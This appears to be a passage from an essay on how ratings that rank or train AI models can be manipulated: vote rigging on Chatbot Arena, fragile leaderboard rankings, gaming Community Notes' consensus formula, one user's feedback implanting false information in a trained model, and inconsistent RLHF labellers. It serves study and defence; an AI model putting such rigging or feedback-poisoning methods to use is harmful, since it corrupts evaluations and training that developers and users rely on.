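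Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested how well the ranking resists false votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They used a simulated copy of the leaderboard and assumed that a manipulator could usually tell which model had written an answer, which they had done in their own tests with over 95% accuracy for most models. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. The manipulator would also have to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second, which gives the site's operators many chances to notice.

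Min, Pang and colleagues reported lower vote counts in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, they found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. The most efficient strategies also used votes on comparisons between other models. Such votes can affect the model's rank because its Bradley-Terry score depends on how strong its opponents appear to be.

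Fleisig and colleagues studied a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and some by as many as 20. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, a gain that took 2,000 false votes in the smaller set might therefore take about 100,000.

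The same study found that a model's rank can rise even when everyone votes honestly. Choosing questions that suit a particular model raised some models by up to 15 places, and so did adding other models to the ranking. Doing both raised one model by 45 places. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this because it concerns how people answer a fixed set of questions about a fixed set of options. Qiu's guarantee also fails, because it assumes that the developer draws the questions at random.

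Fleisig and colleagues tried a defence, modelled on Nauru's voting rule, that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this defence, the largest gain from entering additional models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, to counter skewed choices of prompts. A developer who trains on prompts from volunteers could do the same, although someone would have to decide which groups deserve equal weight.

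All three studies used recorded votes and did not alter the live rankings. They show how far false votes can move a model under the ranking formula, but not how many false votes would get past the site's security or whether anyone has tried to cast them. Chatbot Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding login and other checks. The lack of known attempts is only mildly reassuring, because a patient manipulator's votes would look much like sincere ones.

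Very few votes can affect a ranking when two models are nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM searched for the smallest set of ratings whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

| Ranking | Total ratings | Ratings removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
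| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the leading model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An AI judge labeled both votes atypical. They could reflect mistakes, unusual tastes or deliberate attempts to lower the model's rank, and there is no way to tell which from the votes alone. MT-bench was much more robust, which the researchers attribute to its carefully written questions and expert raters.

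The researchers chose the most influential ratings with hindsight, so a typical voter had far less influence than this. But the result is an exception to the earlier argument that one person among thousands has almost no influence.

### Notes that need support from both sides

Some rating systems try to resist one-sided campaigns by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which began on the social network X, lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and the system predicts their ratings with the formula

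predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous user u is, and f_u and f_n are positions that represent the user's and the note's points of view. The remaining term, i_n, measures support for the note that these points of view don't explain. X shows a note publicly only if i_n exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

Suppose there are two camps of users, at positions 0.5 and −0.5, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the formula fits these ratings exactly with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 1, and the note stays hidden. It stays hidden even if the first camp is nine times as large, because the note's position accounts for that camp's enthusiasm. If both camps rate the note 1, i_n rises to 0.8 and the note appears. (The real system also penalises large values, which would change these numbers somewhat.)

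Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested this formula on X's published data of 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They asked whether a coordinated group could make opposing camps appear to agree. Among notes that scored below the median and had at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten more ratings.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, so someone who honestly reports disliking a note can help make it public. This violates monotonicity, a property that every strategyproof voting rule must have.

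The simulation covered only the central formula. X has other defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that often rate together, and has added protections in response to the research. The 10.7% figure is therefore for the formula alone, and the rate of successful manipulation on the live system could be much lower. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but also have an interest in how secure it appears.

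Hiding a whole category of notes takes far more people. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated users suppressed every targeted note only when they made up about 20% of all raters. Other notes were unaffected. Such a campaign would also be easier to detect, because the number of published notes with the targeted slant would fall.

### Labellers and users who train a model

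False ratings in training data can affect how a model behaves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a single user's upvotes and downvotes could implant false information in a model trained on that feedback. The researchers trained the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial developer's filters would let such feedback through.

None of these studies documents a hired labeller who answered falsely to steer a model, but they weren't designed to find one. Such a labeller would be hard to identify from the data, because a false preference looks the same as a sincere but unusual one. Comparing her labels with what she said in private might expose her, but developers seldom have that information.

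Evidence from leaderboards is a poor substitute for evidence about labellers, because a company promoting its own model has much more to gain than most labellers do. A labeller with strong political views might be an exception, especially on subjects that few other people label.

### Answers without a stable preference

Researchers have much better evidence of another problem, which is that people often give different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets that use scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains people's ratings of conversations with language models, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are.

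In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the exchanges were exactly the same. The researchers sorted these 44 cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to have a real opinion about | 25 | A person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
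| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 |

The researchers inferred the causes, since nobody asked the raters why they had changed their scores. The inconsistent rating of a greeting may matter little, because a developer has no important decision to make about it. The other cases are more worrying because they involve judgments a developer would want to learn from.

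PluriHarms shows that people sometimes rate a prompt differently when it is reworded. The same people rated both prompts in three pairs that had the same meaning but different wording. In 71% of 281 cases, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar one.

Random inconsistency would narrow majorities without favouring either side. If 60% of people prefer a response and half of all answers are replaced by coin tosses, support for it falls to 55%, but it still wins. In PluriHarms, however, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

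Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had removed the same number of annotators at random, because close majorities are easy to overturn. The scale may also explain part of the 13-point gap. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 gives ratings that can't differ much, so she will look consistent whether or not she has thought carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

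Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Age, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of it. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

Unstable answers and lies need different remedies. A strategyproof rule can remove a person's reason to misreport her preference, but no incentive can elicit a settled preference from someone who doesn't have one. The theorems about honesty don't cover such a person, because they assume she has true preferences by which to judge each outcome. Peer prediction, which pays people according to how informative their answers are, might encourage her to think harder, but it can't ensure that she would reach the same view next week.

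Checks for consistency can make lying more effective. If 10 of 100 labellers lie in the same way every time, and the developer removes the less consistent half of the 90 honest ones, the liars' share of the labellers rises from 10% to 18%. The liar in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model also gained her influence by being very consistent.

A developer can find out which topics produce unstable answers by asking some questions twice, with different wording and the responses in a different order. The developer can then rewrite the questions on those topics or give the answers less weight. Reducing the weight of a whole topic, instead of individual labellers, avoids giving extra influence to people who lie consistently.
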